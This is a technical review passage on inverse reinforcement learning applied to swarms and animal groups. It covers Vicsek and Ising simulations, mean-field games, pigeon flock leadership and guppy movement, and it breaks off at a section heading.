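In a given swarm state, expected future reward can still differ between agents. For example, it is higher for a particle inside an aligned cluster than for a stray one. But it is the same for any two agents with the same observation, so one table of values is enough for the whole swarm. The single-agent loop can then be reused, with only the steps that find a policy and measure its performance adapted to a swarm.

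The local value can change over time, because the same observation implies different things about a disordered swarm and an ordered one. Šošić and colleagues show that, under some technical conditions, the local value converges if the swarm settles down, and they optimise this long-run value.

### Greedy and exploring agents

Šošić and colleagues look for a policy by imagining a game between one agent and the swarm around it. The agent works out its best response to the swarm's current behaviour, and all the others adopt that response. This changes the swarm's behaviour, so the agent works out a new response. If the policy stops changing, the swarm has reached a Nash equilibrium in which every agent follows the same policy.

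Learning a best response takes some experimentation. If every particle followed the current best policy, an aligned swarm would provide almost no experience of being misaligned. If every particle moved at random, there would be no common heading to follow. Šošić and colleagues therefore split the swarm into greedy agents, which take the action with the highest Q, and exploring agents, which try actions at random. Everyone's experience updates one shared table:

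Q(o, a) ← (1 − α) Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) ],

where r is the reward received, o′ is the next observation, the maximum is over the next action a′, and α is the learning rate. Half of the agents explore at first, and both their share and the learning rate fall to zero over 200 iterations. Šošić and colleagues could not prove that this procedure converges, although it did in all their simulations.

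They corrected the reward with the maximum-margin method, after averaging the feature expectations over all agents.

### The Vicsek model

In the Vicsek model, each particle moves at constant speed v and updates its heading θ by

θᵢ(t + 1) = average heading of all particles within distance ρ of particle i (itself included) + noise.

Šošić and colleagues simulated 200 particles in a unit square whose opposite edges join. Both ρ and v were 0.1. If the particles were spread evenly, each would have about six others in range. The noise had a standard deviation of 10°, low enough for a flock to form.

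The agents in the learned model observed only their misalignment, the angle between their own heading and the local average. Šošić and colleagues divided this angle into 36 bins of 10° and gave each bin its own feature, so the reward function is a list of 36 numbers. The agents could make 13 turns, from −60° to 60° in steps of 10°, and the discount factor was 0.9. The input was one simulated run, recorded as 200 individual trajectories.

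With one feature per bin, the feature expectations amount to a histogram of how much time the particles spent at each misalignment, with early steps weighted most. At γ = 0.9, the first 20 steps carry 88% of the weight. Because the run began with random headings, the learned reward mainly reflects how the flock formed and only slightly how it flew afterwards.

The learned reward was high for small misalignments and low for large ones. New agents trained on it formed a flock in much the same way as the original particles and then stayed aligned. Šošić and colleagues note that the new flock flew in a different direction because the agents observe only relative headings.

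To measure the match, they used the order parameter

ω = |v₁ + v₂ + … + v_N| / (N v),

where v₁ to v_N are the particles' velocity vectors. It is 1 when all particles head the same way. For 200 random headings it averages about 0.06, and for headings that scatter around a common direction with a standard deviation of 10° it is about 0.98. The swarm with the learned reward came close to the original. A reward learned from the feature expectations of only one agent did considerably worse, a hand-crafted reward did worse still, and random policies came last.

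The full method has an advantage over using one agent's data because it averages over 200 trajectories. Neighbours influence each other, so these are not 200 independent samples. However, Šošić and colleagues found that the more links of neighbours separate two particles, the less information one's heading gives about the other's, so distant particles do add new information.

The comparison with the hand-crafted reward is less impressive, because that reward was positive only in the bin around 0° and treated an error of 20° the same as one of 180°. With noise of 10°, even a particle that aims perfectly lands in a bin 10° wide only about 38% of the time. The cosine of the misalignment would be just as easy to write down and would probably be a stronger baseline. The experiment shows that the learned reward outperformed one crude hand-crafted reward, which is weak evidence that learned rewards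 are better in general.

### The Ising model

The Ising model comes from the study of magnetism. Šošić and colleagues used a 100 × 100 grid of atoms, each with a spin of +1 or −1. Each atom was an agent that interacted with its 24 nearest neighbours and could keep or flip its spin. It observed only its local energy, the number of neighbours with the opposite spin. The demonstrators used majority voting, so each atom adopted the spin of most of its neighbours. As the spins aligned, the total energy fell.

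The results followed the same order as before, with the learned reward nearly reproducing the fall in energy and doing better than both the single-agent version and a hand-crafted reward. The learned reward was neutral for atoms with very high local energy, even though these atoms disagree with nearly all their neighbours. Šošić and colleagues consider this reasonable, because such an atom sits in a well-ordered neighbourhood of the opposite spin. If all 24 neighbours disagree with it, a single flip brings the number of disagreeing neighbours to 0, whereas an atom with 12 disagreeing neighbours has 12 whether it flips or not.

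But this explanation concerns the value of the state, not its immediate reward. Being one flip away from agreement is good because of what comes next, which the Q function should already account for. A simpler explanation may be that the neutral reward reflects a lack of data rather than the atoms' underlying reward function. If the spins start at random, fewer than one atom in a thousand has 20 or more disagreeing neighbours, and majority voting soon eliminates those cases. The maximum-margin method gives almost no weight to a feature that hardly ever occurs in either the recorded or the learned behaviour.

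### When a local reward is enough

Šošić and colleagues assumed that local interactions could reproduce the recorded pattern. This is true of both physics models, but it could fail for a group directed by a controller who sees everything. The researchers worked out which rewards make a given local policy optimal, but did not fully settle when a local reward is enough.

Suppose the policy picks action a₁ (the actions can be relabelled so that this holds for every observation). Let **R** be the list of agent n's rewards in every swarm state, and let P_a contain the probabilities of moving between swarm states when agent n takes action a and the others follow the policy. Let P_o contain the probability of each swarm state given what agent n observes. The policy is optimal for an agent with only local information if and only if

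P_o (P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ **R** ≥ 0 for every action a.

The expression is easiest to read from right to left. Multiplying **R** by (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ gives the value of every swarm state, and the difference P_a₁ − P_a turns these values into the advantage of a₁ over a. P_o then averages that advantage over the swarm states that look the same to the agent. If the agent sees the whole swarm, nothing is averaged, and the advantage must be at least zero in every state.

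For example, suppose two equally likely swarm states look identical to a particle, and turning left gains 3 in one and loses 1 in the other. With only local information, the particle should turn left, because doing so gains 1 on average. With full information, it should turn left only in the first state. Local learning can therefore guarantee good group behaviour only on average. Limited information also makes the inverse problem more ambiguous, because every reward that supports a policy under full information also supports it under local information, but not vice versa.

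### Does a rule-follower have a reward?

A Vicsek particle averages its neighbours' headings and does not maximise any objective. Šošić and colleagues acknowledge that the system has no "true" reward, and they judge the learned reward by its plausibility and by the flock it produces. It is therefore unclear in what sense the learned reward explains the particles' behaviour.

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) call a system a "device" if its outputs are a direct function of its inputs, and an "agent" if it acts to optimise something. They start with equal odds on the two, calculate how probable a recorded trajectory is under a mixture of possible devices and under a mixture of possible goals, and then use Bayes' rule to find the probability that the system is an agent.

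The test case was a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The agent description gave the triangle the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The device description had it choose each move from its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was about 940 times as probable as the device description. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was hundreds of millions of times as probable as the agent description. The device description was also much more probable when the triangle followed the walls, because the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" predicts its path better than a desire to avoid walls does.

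Vicsek particles probably resemble the thermostat, another example from Orseau and colleagues, who did not apply the test to flocks themselves. We can describe a thermostat as switching the heating on below a set temperature or as aiming to keep the room near that temperature, and the two descriptions are about equally simple. Likewise, "turn towards your neighbours' average heading" is about as short as "try to be aligned with your neighbours". In the experiment, the reward was also no shorter than the policy, because the reward has one number for each of the 36 bins and the policy has one turn for each. The usual argument that a reward is more compact than a policy therefore doesn't apply here.

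It is also easy to find a reward for a rule of this kind. In *Meanfield games and model predictive control*, Degond, Herty and Liu (2014) consider agents that look only a very short time ahead. Suppose a particle with heading x pays a cost h(x) for its heading and a cost of ½αu² for turning at rate u, where α now measures how expensive turning is. Over a vanishingly short horizon, its best choice is

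u = −h′(x) / α.

If the cost is half the squared misalignment, h(x) = ½(x − m)², where m is the local average, this becomes u = (m − x)/α. The particle turns towards the average at a rate proportional to its misalignment, which is a continuous version of the averaging rule. More generally, any rule that moves an agent down the slope of some cost is optimal for an agent with almost no foresight.

The steady state of a noisy group can also be described in two ways. *A Nash equilibrium macroscopic closure for kinetic models coupled with Mean-Field Games* (Degond, Liu and Ringhofer, 2012) studies large populations in which each agent moves down a cost slope while random noise disturbs it. It proves that, when location plays no role, the population's steady states are exactly the Nash equilibria of a game whose cost is the original cost plus d log f, where d is the strength of the noise and f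 is the density of agents making the same choice. The extra term acts like a penalty for crowding, but no agent dislikes crowds, and the term only restates the effect of the noise as a preference.

The redescription does gain content once the agents look further ahead. *A mean-field game model for homogeneous flocking* (Grover, Bakshi and Theodorou, 2018) starts from a rule for agents that move along a line. Each agent tends towards a fixed speed in either direction and adjusts its velocity towards the group average, while noise disturbs that velocity. The group has no overall direction until the noise falls below a threshold, when the agents start to move together.

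Grover and colleagues then replaced the pull with agents that choose how to steer. Each agent minimises the long-run average of a penalty that combines the squared difference between its velocity and the group's with its squared steering effort. When steering is heavily penalised, the agents hardly steer, and they split into two opposing streams. When the steering penalty is low enough, they flock, much as in the original rule. With weak noise and an even lower steering penalty, a further stable state appears that the original rule lacks. In this state the velocities cluster around zero, because the agents can now cancel their own drive with little penalty.

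So the rule and the reward predict the same familiar transition but different behaviour when the penalty for steering becomes very small. An experimenter could in principle use such differences to find out which description is right. For the Vicsek particles we already know the answer, because someone programmed the rule. If turning carried a large penalty, an agent that maximises reward would turn less, while a Vicsek particle would carry on averaging. Šošić and colleagues tested their reward only under the conditions in which they had learned it, so their test could not reveal this difference. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) suggests a similar comparison for real groups, fitting models of intrinsic motivation to flock data to see whether they explain the data better than alignment alone.

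The learned reward is more clearly useful for building things, because an engineer who wants robots to flock doesn't need to know whether the demonstrators had a reward at all. The learners flocked even though they could turn by at most 60° per step, while the original particles could turn by any angle at once. A machine with a different body can be trained on the same reward and learn its own way of earning it. *Show me what you want* (2023) applies the same feature-based approach to designing robot swarms from demonstrations.

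### Shared neural networks

A table of 36 bins works because each particle observes a single number. An animal perceives much more, and Yu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Swarm Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Biological Systems*, replaced the tables with neural networks. They kept the swarMDP and combined it with adversarial IRL, which trains two networks against each other. One network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a piece of behaviour comes from the recordings and not from the current policy. The other is the policy, which learns by forward reinforcement learning to earn the reward

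r = log D − log(1 − D).

This reward is high when behaviour resembles the recordings. Training alternates between the two networks, and the discriminator must detect subtler differences as the policy improves, until the policy's behaviour is hard to tell from the recorded behaviour. In Yu and colleagues' PS-AIRL method, all agents share one policy network and one discriminator, so every agent's experience trains both.

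Despite the paper's title, all the data came from simulations. In one task, rendezvous, agents try to get close to one another. Yu and colleagues trained the demonstrators for this task on a known reward. In the other task, the demonstrators were Vicsek particles. The table shows the results for the smallest and largest groups, with 150 recorded trajectories. The rendezvous score is the total true reward per episode, so values closer to zero are better. The Vicsek score is the order parameter, averaged here over the 300 steps of an episode.

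| | Rendezvous, 5 agents | Rendezvous, 20 agents | Vicsek, 5 agents | Vicsek, 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | −38.9 | −52.8 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| PS-AIRL | −52.3 | −62.8 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Behavioural cloning | −67.9 | −88.7 | 0.69 | 0.81 |

PS-AIRL beat cloning in every setting, and its results varied much less between runs. Yu and colleagues describe its performance as close to that of the demonstrators. That is fair for the Vicsek particles but too favourable for the five rendezvous agents, whose score was about a third worse than the demonstrators'.

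The comparison with cloning, which the earlier swarm study lacked, supports using IRL to imitate a group. Cloning probably does worse because it learns only from the recorded situations, and small errors lead the agents into situations that the recordings don't cover. PS-AIRL practises in the simulator, so it can learn to recover from such errors.

There is much less evidence about the reward itself. Yu and colleagues plotted the learned reward for one agent at one moment in each task. It was higher if an agent driving away from the group turned, and if a Vicsek particle that needed to rotate anticlockwise did so. Both plots make sense, but almost any reward that produced the right behaviour would look similar at such moments. The Vicsek particles have no true reward to compare with the learned one, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. The rendezvous task did have a true reward, which they used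 to score the agents' behaviour but did not compare with the learned reward.

### Populations as a single decision-maker

With thousands of agents, it is easier to track proportions than individuals. A mean-field game describes the population by a distribution μ, which gives the share of agents in each state. Each agent's reward r(s, a, μ) depends on its own state and action and on μ, but not on any particular neighbour. In equilibrium, the policy is a best response to μ, and μ is the distribution that results when everyone follows that policy. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) explain in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* that such an equilibrium approximates a Nash equilibrium when the population is large but finite.

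A method from 2018 simplified the inverse problem by treating the whole population as one decision-maker. This decision-maker's state is the distribution μ, its action is the policy that everyone follows, and its reward is the population's average reward. Any single-agent IRL method can then infer that average reward. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Individual-Level Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games*, showed that this works only if the agents are fully cooperative. A single decision-maker maximises the average reward by accounting for how its policy changes μ, whereas a self-interested agent takes μ as given.

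Suppose a large flock divides itself between two feeders. A bird at the rich feeder gets 1 − p, where p is the share of birds there, and a bird at the poor feeder always gets 0.2. Self-interested birds crowd into the rich feeder until it is no better than the poor one. This happens at p = 0.8, and every bird then gets 0.2. A single decision-maker would send only 40% of the birds to the rich feeder, which raises the average to 0.36. (Chen and colleagues describe the cooperative optimum as the best of the equilibria. In this example it isn't an equilibrium at all, because a bird at the poor feeder would gain by moving.)

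Suppose a researcher sees 80% of the birds at the rich feeder and wants to know how much they mind crowding. The researcher writes the reward there as 1 − cp and solves for c. If the birds are self-interested, both feeders must give the same reward, so 1 − 0.8c = 0.2 and c = 1. If the researcher assumes instead that the flock maximises its average reward, the same 80% implies c = 0.5. A cooperative bird also considers the crowding it causes for others, so a smaller c is enough to keep it away. If the birds are actually self-interested, the cooperative model is wrong by a factor of two about how much each bird minds crowding. The error would be hard to notice, because the model would still predict the right split if the poor feeder improved.

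Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by inferring the individual's reward from individual trajectories. They estimate μ at each time step by counting the recorded agents in each state, then hold it fixed, so that each agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem. The algorithm adjusts the reward until no policy would have earned more than the recorded agents did, given what the population was doing. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) describes an adversarial version from 2023 that also uses the recorded distribution in place of the one the reward would produce.

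Individual trajectories also provide more data. A run with 100 agents yields 100 trajectories but only one record of the population. Of the five small simulated models used as tests, two were cooperative, and both methods did well on these, though the individual-level method needed fewer runs. On the other three, which represented investment, the spread of malware, and rock-paper-scissors, the individual-level method came close to the demonstrators, while the population-level method had larger errors.

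Chen and colleagues then changed the transition rules and compared the behaviour that the learned and true rewards would produce. They measured the distance between the two policies, with 0 meaning no difference:

| | Individual-level method | Population-level method |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | 0.31 | 1.13 |
| Malware | 0.41 | 1.47 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 7.09 | 7.55 |

This is a better test of a reward than most, because the true reward was known and the conditions were new. The difference was large for investment and malware but small for rock-paper-scissors. It had little effect on the agents' returns. In the investment model, these averaged −35.5 and −35.9, compared with −35.1 under the true reward. In simulated battles between two groups of 64 agents, the individual-level method was again more accurate when each agent had its own interests.

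Chen and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data, the true reward is among the solutions their method can find. It may not be the only solution, since a reward of zero everywhere also qualifies. They accept any reward function that fits because, in their view, it explains the demonstrations. This is a weak notion of explanation, since two researchers could use the same recordings to draw opposite conclusions about what the agents want.

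Alkır and colleagues deal with the ambiguity by trying mainly to recover the policy. They choose the policy with the greatest causal entropy among all those that keep the population's distribution as observed and match its average features. They prove that their algorithms converge, a guarantee the swarm method lacked, but they assume that the distribution and the feature averages are known exactly. In simulations of malware and consumer choice, the recovered policies closely matched the demonstrators'.

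Even the individual-level method gives every agent the same reward function. "Individual" here means a representative member of the population, and the model cannot describe an agent that follows one particular neighbour or places more value on being near others than the rest do.

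## A pigeon flock: a separate reward for each bird

A reward shared by every member of a flock cannot describe a bird that prefers to follow one particular neighbour. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Bird Flocking Behavior*, Pinsler, Maag and colleagues (2018) instead inferred a separate reward for each pigeon. They had good reason to expect the birds to differ, because Nagy, Ákos and colleagues (2010), in *Hierarchical group dynamics in pigeon flocks*, had already analysed the same recordings without using rewards and found that some pigeons consistently lead and others follow.

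### From GPS tracks to features

Nagy and colleagues fitted 13 homing pigeons with 16-gram GPS loggers that recorded their positions every 0.2 seconds. The birds made 11 free flights of about 12 minutes each around their loft and four homing flights from about 14 km away, mostly in flocks of nine or ten. Horizontal positions were accurate to 1–2 m, but altitudes were much less accurate. Nagy and colleagues considered the data too coarse to establish where each bird was within the flock, but good enough to compare the birds' directions, because most of the error averages out over a long track. ELTE's notes to the released files, *Trajectory Data*, explain that the team also smoothed the tracks and filled gaps by interpolation.

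Pinsler and colleagues discarded every time step in which any bird had missing data, was more than 200 m from the flock's average position, or flew slower than 1.5 m/s. They cut the remaining tracks into stretches of equal length. Their flight model is a double integrator, in which a bird's state is its position and velocity in three dimensions and its action is its acceleration:

new position = position + 0.2 × velocity

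new velocity = velocity + 0.2 × acceleration.

The model has no wind and no limit on how sharply a bird can turn. Pinsler and colleagues recomputed the velocities and accelerations from the positions to fit the model's equations. This magnifies measurement error. An independent error of 1 cm in each position becomes an error of about 0.6 m/s² in the acceleration. Smoothing removes much of this noise, but probably also removes some of the birds' quickest movements.

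The reward is a weighted sum of features. All except effort describe a bird's relation to another bird, or to the flock's average.

| Feature | Definition | What a positive weight rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Attraction | Minus the squared distance | Staying close |
| Repulsion | Minus a bell curve of the distance, with a width of 3 m | Not crowding |
| Alignment | Cosine of the angle between the headings | Flying the same way |
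| Back distance | Grows as the other bird gets further ahead | Flying behind the other bird |
| Right distance | Grows as the other bird gets further to the left | Flying to the other bird's right |
| Effort | A penalty that grows with acceleration | Smooth flight |

Together, attraction and repulsion set a preferred distance. For a bird with a single neighbour, the combined reward peaks at 4.2 m if the repulsion weight is 49 times the attraction weight. If the ratio is below 18, the reward peaks at zero distance. The preferred distance therefore depends on measurements at a scale of a few metres, where the GPS positions are least reliable.

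Some of these features have independent support. In *Interaction rules underlying group decisions in homing pigeons*, Pettit, Perna and colleagues (2013) tracked pairs of pigeons and found that the birds aligned with each other and moved closer or further apart depending on the distance between them. The birds also responded more strongly to a neighbour in front, which the attraction feature cannot express because it treats all directions alike.

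A more serious omission is that no feature refers to home, even though the main experiment used a homing flight. The learned rewards can explain why a pigeon stays with the flock, but not why the flock flies towards the loft. If one bird leads because it is keener than the others to get home, the model can represent this only indirectly, perhaps as a weaker preference for company.

### Replacing the normaliser

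Pinsler and colleagues used the maximum-entropy model, in which a flight's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. If u is the list of a bird's accelerations over a stretch and r(u) is the total reward, then

P(u) = exp(r(u)) / ∫ exp(r(ũ)) dũ.

The integral in the denominator, called the normaliser, runs over every flight the bird could have made. A flight of 150 time steps is a list of 450 numbers. The classic method avoids listing the flights by computing a complete policy, but this requires a value for every state. Dividing each of a bird's six state coordinates into only 100 bins would give a trillion states.

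Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, proposed looking only at flights close to the recorded one. There, the total reward is roughly quadratic:

r(ũ) ≈ r(u) + gᵀ(ũ − u) + ½ (ũ − u)ᵀ H (ũ − u),

where g (the gradient) contains the slopes of the reward at the recorded flight and H (the Hessian) contains its curvatures. The exponential of this expression is a bell curve, whose integral has a known formula. This is the Laplace approximation, and it gives

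log P(u) ≈ ½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π,

where d is the number of accelerations in the list. The first term penalises rewards under which the recorded flight lies on a slope instead of at a peak, and the second favours rewards that make the peak steep. Gradient-based optimisation then finds the weights with the highest likelihood, without solving the forward problem at each step.

Suppose a bird chooses a single acceleration u, and its reward is −½k(u − m)², which has weight k and peaks at m. The approximation is then exact, and the log-likelihood is −½k(u − m)² + ½ log k, apart from a constant. The best-fitting k is 4 if the bird misses the peak by 0.5 m/s², and 1 if it misses by 1 m/s². The weight measures only how closely the bird keeps to the peak, so a clumsy bird and a bird that cares little will get the same weight if they miss by the same amount.

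The approximation assumes only that the flight is locally optimal, meaning that small changes would not have improved it. Levine and Koltun give the example of a driver who takes every turn perfectly on a needlessly long route. The assumption suits pigeons, which may not take the best route home, but it also means that the fit never compares the flock's route with a very different one.

### Other birds as part of the surroundings

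In each bird's decision process, the state contains only that bird's position and velocity. The other birds appear in the features, as objects moving along their recorded tracks. Pinsler and colleagues could therefore solve nine small problems separately instead of one large problem whose joint state would have 54 coordinates.

In an equilibrium, it is legitimate to take the other birds' policies as given. But a policy includes how a bird would react to changes, and the model uses only the other birds' recorded tracks. If pigeon A swerved in the model, the others would carry on exactly as they did in the recording.

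This is a particular problem for inferring leadership. Suppose bird A turns left and the others copy it 0.4 seconds later. The model fitted to A takes the others' turn as fixed, and because the likelihood covers the whole stretch of flight at once, it treats A as if it knew about that turn in advance. A reward for staying with the flock then explains A's turn almost as well as the followers' turns, and most of the evidence about who influenced whom is lost.

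### How closely the learned bird flew

In their main test, Pinsler and colleagues used two consecutive 30-second stretches (150 steps each) of a homing flight by nine pigeons. They learned pigeon A's reward from the first stretch, computed the flight that maximised it, and measured how far this flight was from A's real one. They did this with four feature sets. "All" has separate features for each of the other birds, and "AllAvg" adds features for the flock's average. "Base" uses the flock's average and the summed repulsion from the other birds, and "R/B" includes the right-distance and back-distance features.

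| Feature set | Root-mean-square error, training stretch | Root-mean-square error, test stretch |
|---|---|---|
| AllAvg | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| All | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Base | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| R/B | 0.23 | 0.27 |

AllAvg fitted the training stretch best, but its error doubled on the test stretch, as did All's. This looks like overfitting. Attraction, repulsion and alignment towards each of eight neighbours require 24 weights, which are hard to estimate from 30 seconds of flight in a tight flock because the distances to different neighbours tend to rise and fall together. Base did equally well on both stretches, though Pinsler and colleagues think it unlikely that real birds keep track of the flock's average.

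The differences on the test stretch are too small to rank the feature sets, since they come from one bird over half a minute. Pinsler and colleagues give no unit for the errors, but if they are in metres, all of them are much smaller than the GPS error. The most important omission is a simple baseline, such as a bird that copies the flock's average velocity. A simulated bird flying among its neighbours' recorded tracks will end up near the real pigeon A as long as it stays in the flock, whatever reward it has learned.

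Pinsler and colleagues then learned a reward for every bird, one at a time, and the resulting tracks stayed close together. They did the same for a free flight, which involves more turning. They also applied a reward learned on a homing flight to a free flight and got what they call a "sensible policy". This is a better test than repeating the original conditions, but the evidence is a plot of the tracks with no measure of error. The flight model was also the same in both cases, so other rewards that are equivalent under that model would have transferred equally well.

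### Two ways to find a leader

Nagy and colleagues had identified leaders by timing. For each pair of birds i and j, they calculated

C(τ) = average over time of vᵢ(t) · vⱼ(t + τ),

where vᵢ and vⱼ are the birds' velocities scaled to length 1, and looked for the delay τ at which C is highest. If the peak is at 0.4 seconds, j tends to take up i's heading 0.4 seconds later, so i counts as the leader. About 63% of pairs had a clear leader, with an average delay of 0.37 seconds. In 12 of the 15 flights the links contained no loops, so no bird was indirectly following itself. Birds that led on free flights also tended to lead on homing flights, with a correlation of 0.80. (A delay does not prove copying, because two birds that react to the same landmark at different speeds would produce one too.)

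Pinsler and colleagues used the reward weights to look for leaders. They normalised each bird's weight on a feature by subtracting the flock's mean and dividing by the flock's standard deviation. If bird a's normalised weight for bird p was above 1.0, they counted a as a follower of p, reasoning that p strongly influenced a's reward.

The features for all the other birds often produced loops. The right-distance and back-distance features gave more plausible hierarchies, but Pinsler and colleagues had chosen them because Nagy and colleagues had found that leaders tend to fly in front and to the left. Yomosa, Mizuguchi and colleagues (2015), in *Coordinated Behaviour in Pigeon Flocks*, likewise found that the order in which pigeons turn is closely tied to their front-to-back order. A reward for flying behind a certain bird may therefore only restate the follower's position in the flock. Even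 with these features, Pinsler and colleagues could not produce a consistent hierarchy across flights.

Part of the problem is that the threshold is relative to the flock, so some links will almost always appear. If the weights were pure noise with a normal distribution, about 16% would exceed 1.0, which is roughly 11 links among the 72 ordered pairs of nine birds. The formula also appears to compare different birds' weights for the same potential leader. If so, a leader whom all the others follow equally strongly would be classed as having no followers, and a bird could be classed as a follower of several others merely because it flies more precisely, which gives it larger weights.

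The birds themselves may also be inconsistent. *Switching hierarchical leadership mechanism in homing flight of pigeon flocks* (2016) describes a long-term leader on smooth stretches and temporary leaders at sudden turns. *Dynamic Leadership Mechanism in Homing Pigeon Flocks* (Xie and Zhang, 2024) reports a similar change using acceleration data. *Intermittence and connectivity of interactions in pigeon flock flights* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports that in free flights a pigeon usually aligns with only one or two neighbours at a time, for about 3.5 seconds, and that how often a given pair interacts differs from flight to flight. A fixed weight for each pair averages over these changes. *Reciprocal relationships in collective flights of homing pigeons* (2011) reports that the most common delay between two birds is zero, so a strict hierarchy may not fully explain the flock.

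Still, timing shows a stable pattern that did not appear in the reward weights. Santos, Neupert and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal and Contextual Consistency of Leadership in Homing Pigeon Flocks*, reanalysed the same four homing flights and found that leader-follower relations repeated both within and between flights, and that longer segments gave more repeatable results. Their standard segment was 2.5 minutes, five times as long as the stretches in the IRL experiment, so too little data may explain part of the failure. In three other flocks, *Robustness of flight leadership relations in pigeons* (2016) reports a correlation of 0.72 between untrained birds' ranks before and after some of their flockmates received extra solo training. Pinsler and colleagues suggest using reaction delays to learn hierarchies in future.

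### Later models of pigeon flocks

In *Learning swarm behaviour from a flock of homing pigeons*, Islam (2026) took the hierarchy as given and asked what followers try to achieve. The study uses inverse optimal control, which is control engineers' name for much the same problem as IRL, with costs in place of rewards. Each of nine followers tries to match the track of the bird ahead of it, delayed by the time Nagy and colleagues measured. The cost is a weighted sum of squared differences in position, squared differences in velocity and squared accelerations.

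In all the results Islam lists, the weights on position are zero, those on velocity are small and those on horizontal acceleration are large. Islam suggests that the pigeons might be saving energy and matching velocity more than position. But the weights are far from certain. One pigeon's weights on horizontal acceleration are about 5 in one flight and about 300 in another. Islam acknowledges that the flights were too similar to one another to give a unique solution.

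The sizes of the weights are also hard to interpret, because position, velocity and acceleration have different units. Islam fixed the weight on vertical acceleration at 1, but altitude is the least accurate measurement. Noisy altitudes look like vigorous vertical movement, which the model can fit only by penalizing it lightly compared with horizontal acceleration. A zero weight on position would also leave cohesion unexplained, since a follower that had drifted 50 m away would have no reason to return as long as it matched its leader's velocity.

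Other researchers have modelled the same homing flights without rewards or individual differences. Dieck Kattas, Xu and Small (2012), in *Dynamical Modeling of Collective Behavior from Pigeon Flight Data*, left out leaders and fitted one rule to all the birds in a flight. This rule, which included attraction and repulsion that depended on distance, was enough to produce realistic group movement. Gao, Barzel and Yan (2024), in *Learning interpretable dynamics of stochastic complex systems from experimental data*, used neural networks to infer a single equation of motion with terms for self-propulsion, cohesion, alignment and noise. This equation closely resembles a version of the Vicsek model in which neighbours change a bird's acceleration. So pigeons staying together is not evidence that they have different rewards, or any rewards.

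Even the maximum-entropy formula can be used without assuming that the birds are trying to maximise anything. *Statistical mechanics for natural flocks of birds* (2011) describes a maximum-entropy model of starlings that reproduces the measured correlations between neighbours' headings and correctly predicts, with no free parameters, how order spreads through the whole flock. The weighted sum in the model's exponent is an energy, as in physics.

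Leadership requires some difference between birds, but not necessarily in what they want. *Entropy-production cost limits hierarchical decision-making in homing pigeon flocks* (Ghosh, Rai and colleagues, 2026) simulates birds that turn back towards home whenever they are more than 74° off course. When one bird corrects its heading, each of the others copies it with a probability that depends on the first bird's rank. The birds are otherwise identical, so in this model a bird leads because others copy it. When all birds had equal influence, the simulated flocks kept closer to the direction of home than real flocks of two, four and eight pigeons did. Letting influence fall with rank corrected this, and the fall needed to match the data was gentler in larger flocks. The same pattern of influence fitted the turning delays that Nagy and colleagues recorded in a flock of nine.

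## Guppies in a tank: company against shelter

The pigeon model had no feature for home, so it could not show how a bird weighs staying with the flock against flying home. It also gave a single number for each weight, without indicating how precise it was. Schafer, Wikle and Hooten (2022) addressed both problems in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Collective Animal Movement*, using films of guppies that had a sheltered corner to swim to.

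Their method works with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed. The cost-to-go of a state is minus its value.

### Paying to change the odds

The method relies on the linearly solvable Markov decision process, which Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, describes in detail. Yamaguchi and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their worms. The agent has no list of actions. Instead, it can replace the passive dynamics p(s′|s), which describe what happens if it makes no effort, with other probabilities u(s′|s), at a penalty of

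Σ u(s′|s) log( u(s′|s) / p(s′|s) ), summing over the next states s′.

The penalty is zero if the agent changes nothing, and it grows as u departs from p. The agent can never reach a state that the passive dynamics rule out.

Todorov's simplest example is a coin toss in which heads costs 1, tails costs nothing and the passive coin is fair. Leaving the coin alone costs 0.5 on average. Making it always land tails avoids that cost but adds a penalty of log 2, or about 0.69. A coin that lands heads 27% of the time has the lowest total cost, 0.38, of which 0.27 comes from the heads and 0.11 from the penalty.

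Now suppose an observer sees heads 27% of the time and wants to infer the costs. If the passive coin is fair, heads must cost 1 more than tails. But if the passive coin already lands heads 27% of the time, the agent has no preference. The costs the method infers always depend on what the agent would have done without trying.

When there are many steps, the agent also has to consider the cost-to-go v(s′) of the next state. If r(s) is the immediate cost of state s, then

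v(s) = r(s) + min Σ u(s′|s) [ log( u(s′|s) / p(s′|s) ) + v(s′) ],

where the minimum is over all the probabilities u that the agent could choose. The best choice has the same closed form as in the worm study, with the signs reversed:

u(s′|s) = p(s′|s) exp(−v(s′)) / Z(s), with Z(s) = Σ p(s′|s) exp(−v(s′)).

With this choice, the sum in the first equation equals −log Z(s), which gives

r(s) = v(s) + log Z(s).

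(If the task never ends, the right side also includes the average cost per step.)

Unlike classic maximum-entropy IRL, this method does not solve the forward problem again for every reward. Researchers count how often the agents moved from one state to another, find the v that makes those counts most likely, and compute the immediate costs from the last formula. Todorov shows that finding v is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not the global one.

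The method is convenient, but *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that it estimates a value function, which may not carry over to different dynamics the way a reward function can. The last formula converts the value function into a reward function, but only for the passive dynamics that the researcher assumed.

### A range of costs instead of one answer

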